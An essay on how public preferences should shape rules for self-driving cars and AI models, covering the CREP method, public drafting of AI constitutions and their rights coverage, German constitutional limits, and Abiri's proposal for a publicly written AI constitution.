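Researchers have surveyed the public about rationing health care for more than 20 years, but according to *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, it is still unclear what role the answers should play in justifying a policy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a role for them in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They think a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, however common it is. But they deny that philosophers can replace the public, because philosophers disagree with one another and the wording of a question can sway their intuitions too.

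Their procedure adapts reflective equilibrium, the Rawlsian method that Brändle and Schmidt also use, and works as follows:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements about particular cases.
2. They screen, or "launder", these judgements. They discard any that depend on wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood, and check that the respondents represent the population and understood the facts.
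3. Where feasible, citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue, which helps to clarify what people mean and where their values conflict.
4. A smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people compares the remaining judgements with leading moral theories.
5. This group recommends a policy to the democratic process.

The group looks at how many theories support a given preference, on the grounds that a policy with several independent justifications can be justified to more people. It dismisses a preference that most reasonable theories reject, even if nearly everyone holds it. Unlike a person following Rawls's method, the group does not revise the theories.

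Savulescu and colleagues applied the method to three preferences from the Moral Machine and to a preference for saving people without disabilities from another study.

| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | Against | For | For, at least if the age gap is large | More deliberation |
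| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Dismissed |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | For only if the disability is very severe, such as permanent unconsciousness | More deliberation and evidence |

The method deals convincingly with the preference about sex, because a preference that no serious theory supports is probably a prejudice. It is less helpful where theories disagree. Two of the three theories support saving more lives, and the same two give at least some support to saving the young, but the method gives only the first preference a strong claim. The group therefore has to judge how much weight to give each theory's support, as well as which theories to include. If it added a strict egalitarian theory, under which a coin toss decides between saving one person and saving five, the theories would be evenly divided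 on whether to save more lives.

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for such cases. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), Savulescu adds that it is still unclear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

The screening step also let through data that needed more scrutiny. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine results robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. But Bigman and Gray had already found that most people chose to treat young and old equally when a survey offered that option. Checking only how a question presents its options will not reveal that it leaves one out.

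Another part of the screening compares what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Savulescu and colleagues would use such evidence to correct survey answers. This makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour, but people's behaviour can fall short of their principles. In an earlier study of self-driving cars, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. Yet participants rated their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families at 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Correcting their stated principle to match what they would buy would favour passengers, which German and EU vehicle law restricts. Savulescu and colleagues also want laws to stop buyers from choosing settings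 that favour passengers.

Experts do all the drafting. Savulescu and colleagues describe them as representatives who look for coherence among the public's intuitions and principles instead of their own, but nobody elects them and the public has no vote on their recommendation. Savulescu and colleagues defend this arrangement by pointing to the technical difficulty of the subject. That defence is adequate for an advisory body, which is all the experts are meant to be, since their recommendation must still go through democratic politics. The procedure would improve the evidence that reaches a parliament, but it would not entitle a carmaker to install the result.

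### Letting the public write a model's rules

Developers of language models have tried giving the public a more direct part in drafting. The experiments build on Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer writes a constitution, which is a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, a model criticises and revises its own replies using these principles. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better follows a principle, and further training makes such replies more likely. Because people can read the principles, they can also propose and reject them, which they could not do with the weights of a utility function.

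Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to help write such a list. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had already heard of generative AI. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

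Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. Group A contained about 65% of the participants. If everyone in group A but only half of group B supported a statement, it would score 0.5 and fail, despite support from about 82% of all participants. Either group can block a statement, so the process is stricter than majority rule, though Caputo calls it a kind of majority rule.

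However, the score protects groups that vote differently, which may not be the groups that most need protection. If 5% of participants belonged to a persecuted religion but otherwise voted like everyone else, they would not form a separate group and could not block anything. Huang and colleagues also made a technical choice in setting the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

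Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other Anthropic's. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Human raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

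*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked people to judge replies instead of proposing rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each considered 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time.

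That figure does not show that people endorse 80% of the Spec, because they never read it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, which may have raised agreement.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided internally which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, but not proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups. It had reasons that participants may not have considered, such as the risk of mass manipulation, but it did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also warned that public input is less likely to change a rule the more fundamental the rule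 is. National constitutions protect their basic rules in a similar way, but OpenAI alone can amend its own rules.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, automated most of the drafting because they wanted a method that could handle input from millions of people. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses people's general statements about how AI should behave and the reasons they give for preferring one reply to another. The reasons matter because a choice by itself fits many principles. For example, when a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", one annotator preferred the longer of two replies, but only because the shorter one seemed snarky.

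The method first uses a language model to rewrite each statement or reason as a general principle. Software then groups similar principles, a language model summarises each group, and software scores the summaries and selects the best. Bell and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets and produced a constitution of ten principles. They compared it with one that software had inferred from people's choices without using their reasons. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

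The rival constitution was weak competition because it consisted mostly of advice on style, such as using clear paragraphs. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set and rated the rival's principles somewhat fairer. Bell and colleagues offer their constitution only as a candidate. They insist that the people it would affect should discuss and ratify it, because those who supplied the statements and reasons had never seen the resulting principles.

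### Whether the public's rules protected rights

Of these projects, only the one by Huang and colleagues produced a full public constitution that can be compared with a developer's own. As written, the public constitution protected fewer rights than the developer's.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Included | Included |
| Equality and discrimination | Included | Included |
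| Privacy | Included | Included |
| Freedom of expression, conscience and religion | Included | Absent |
| Freedom of assembly and association | Included | Absent |
| Property | Included | Absent |
| Taking part in government | Included | Absent |
| Education, health care and standard of living | Included | Absent |
| Accessibility for disabled people | Absent | Included |

The public version does refer in general terms to "human rights to freedom", and it asks the model to be as law-abiding as possible.

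Even the rights in the public version came largely from the developers. Its principles on torture and slavery, on human rights and on universal equality came from the researchers' 21 opening statements. The researchers had based these three on Anthropic's constitution, and participants endorsed them. Opening statements supporting free speech and democracy did not reach the final text. This doesn't show that Americans reject either, since the statement on free speech also covered "potentially harmful or offensive content", which may have reduced its support.

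The public constitution also leaves open whether rights outweigh the common good, the question that divides defenders of rights from defenders of aggregation. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither won enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles.

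The behaviour of the trained models suggests the opposite. Huang and colleagues gave the models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, and checked whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the improvement was particularly large on disability. This is good evidence that public drafting need not make a model more prejudiced. But the test did not cover privacy, religious freedom or most of the other rights in the table, so it cannot show that the public's rules protected rights better overall.

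The other two projects provide less evidence. OpenAI's participants wanted looser limits on some content, which would give users more freedom of expression but might expose others to manipulation. The ten principles from Bell and colleagues include impartiality and avoiding harmful information but mention neither rights nor law.

### Law and rights in developers' current rules

Anthropic's original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, along with sources such as Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). Several of the constitution's opening principles closely follow the Declaration's articles. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* notes that this version never explicitly refers to human rights, although it covers related values such as privacy, equal treatment, political freedom and the rule of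 law.

The report that the revision dropped human rights is therefore correct about the term and the reference to the Declaration, but some of what the term covers remains. The omission still matters because treaties and decades of court decisions address when a government may limit a named right, and listing "privacy" as a value provides no such guidance. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, asks what the omission could mean when models assist with surveillance or armed conflict, where a user may have strong reasons to trade one person's privacy for another's safety.

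The new constitution relies mainly on the model's judgement, but it also contains hard constraints that the model must never break. Most of these forbid helping to cause large-scale catastrophes, such as a group seizing illegitimate control over society. They work like Nozick's side constraints, but few protect an individual against smaller wrongs, such as unequal treatment by an employer that uses the model. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* recommends adding a bill of rights and supervision from outside the company.

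OpenAI's rules refer to the law more explicitly. The February 2025 Model Spec made "comply with applicable laws" a platform rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The September 2025 version added a commitment to human rights. Neither provision specifies which country's law applies or what the model should do when a law violates a human right.

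Both companies still decide what goes into these documents. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Spec as an evolving document and collective alignment as one way the public can influence it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions an earlier pilot with about 1,000 people that informed some changes. But the company has closed its public feedback form, and no published rule obliges it to accept what the public recommends. Kolt and colleagues criticise company-written rules in general for lacking sufficient public input or scrutiny. A company can consult widely and ignore the answers, whereas a parliament that loses voters' support can lose power.

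### From preferences to statutes

In their reply to Harris, Paulo and colleagues pointed out that public preferences can change the law within constitutional limits. If most Germans want cars to spare the young, they can vote for a party that promises to lift the ban on weighing age. Survey results can prompt such a campaign or inform the debate, but parliament must vote to change what a manufacturer may do.

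Lawmaking also forces people to settle details that a survey can leave open. A bill on age would have to state whether a 50-year-old counts as old, how many additional deaths would outweigh a child's life, and what the car should do when it cannot estimate someone's age. Opponents could object to each answer and propose amendments. Some people who choose to save the child in a dilemma might oppose the bill once they saw its wording, so the debate would test whether people still support the preference as a general rule.

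Paulo and colleagues quote the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, on Germany's rules. He thought it was fine to rely on well-informed specialists, but "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences", especially where the specialists disagreed.

This is a fair criticism of the Ethics Commission, whose members the transport minister chose. It has less force against the 2021 statute, which an elected parliament passed. It is strongest on whether a car may kill one person to save five, because neither citizens nor their representatives have decided that question. The European Commission's 2020 expert group, which Bonnefon chaired, also called for public involvement. The criticism and the group's call are good reasons to consult citizens before legislating, but they don't make the results binding, because a person can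 have a right to be heard without having the power to decide.

### What an ordinary majority cannot change

An ordinary majority in the German parliament could repeal the ban on weighing age, but it could not change a constitutional right. Amending the Basic Law takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Even then, the amendment may not affect the principle of human dignity.

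One reason for this difference is that a constitutional limit would never constrain parliament if parliament could remove it simply by passing a statute that violated it. Another is that people in the majority can usually rely on ordinary politics, while a homeless person may need a right precisely because most voters are indifferent. A right that lasted only as long as an ordinary majority supported it would give that person no additional protection.

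Paulo and colleagues accept that majority opinion has an important role in public morality, except when a majority turns against an identifiable minority. They imagine a population in which 70% are elderly and vote to save the elderly before the young. Requiring a larger majority makes such a result harder to achieve, because supporters of a change usually need votes from several parties and regions. But two-thirds of a parliament can share a prejudice, and the requirement can also let a minority preserve a bad rule. Waldron's objection to judicial review also remains, because someone has to interpret the right, and in Germany judges do.

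After the Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked aircraft, a statute that favoured people of high social status would almost certainly fail. It is less certain whether a statute that favoured the young would fail, because the Court has not ruled on a general age rule for cars. If a statute required cars to save the greater number, the Court would have to decide whether its judgment also covers rules that reduce everyone's risk in advance.

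Germany could not settle the matter alone, because a manufacturer relying on EU approval would still have to obey the EU's own ban on weighing personal characteristics.

The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute before anyone is harmed. This is a major advantage of deciding by statute whom a car may kill, since a manufacturer's private decision might come to light only after an accident.

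If the vote of an elected majority cannot remove a constitutional right, neither can a majority of visitors to a website. They can argue for an amendment, and strong survey evidence may persuade legislators to support one. But until the amendment passes, what the right requires does not depend on how many people want to change it.

### A publicly written constitution for AI

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes combining public drafting with the force of law. Abiri argues that AI systems increasingly exercise authority over people but lack legitimacy, because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision and because the system does not belong to a political community whose members share norms and argue about them.

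He thinks Anthropic's method partly solves the first problem because the public can read and criticise the general principles, though it does not show why a model gave a particular answer. It does not solve the second problem, since a private company chooses the principles and asks everyone else to trust its choice.

Abiri proposes that citizens write the constitution through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require or strongly encourage developers to use it in training every frontier model operating in the jurisdiction, including privately run ones. Special AI courts would apply its principles to concrete disputes and build up case law, which developers could also use in training.

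Participants in Huang and colleagues' experiment approved broad principles such as honesty and respect for autonomy, but did not decide what to do when these conflict. The courts would decide such conflicts. For example, if a user asked a model to hide a serious diagnosis from an elderly parent, a court could hear arguments about the parent's right to know, publish its reasons, and revise its position in a later case. A model could learn more from such decisions than from a general principle of autonomy.

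Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment because it depends on two unproven premises. The first is that AI will greatly change who holds power in society, which looks much more plausible now than it did in 2024. The second is that training a model on a constitution makes the model follow it. Without a reliable test of the second premise, citizens could write excellent rules and have no way of knowing whether the model obeyed them.

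Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, raise an objection to fair procedures in general. If many participants hold harmful values, a fair negotiation among them may endorse those values. A public constitution for AI could, for example, instruct models to discourage people from leaving the majority religion. Abiri's emphasis on a community's shared values increases this risk, because a minority's complaint may be that it does not share those values. An authoritarian government could also exploit a requirement to train on an official constitution by staging the consultations and writing the text itself.

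The best protection is to place the AI constitution below the national constitution and human rights law. Legislators would enact it by statute, and the ordinary constitutional court could strike down any provision that violated a right, including developers' and users' freedom of expression. This would meet much of the objection, but only in a democracy with independent courts.

It would also change the source of the document's authority. Abiri is concerned with sociological legitimacy, and taking part in drafting might well make people more willing to accept the result. But most people would never attend a hearing or sit in an assembly, and those who did would have no general mandate to bind the rest. The document could bind people who took no part because their elected legislature had enacted it, and a later legislature could amend or repeal it.
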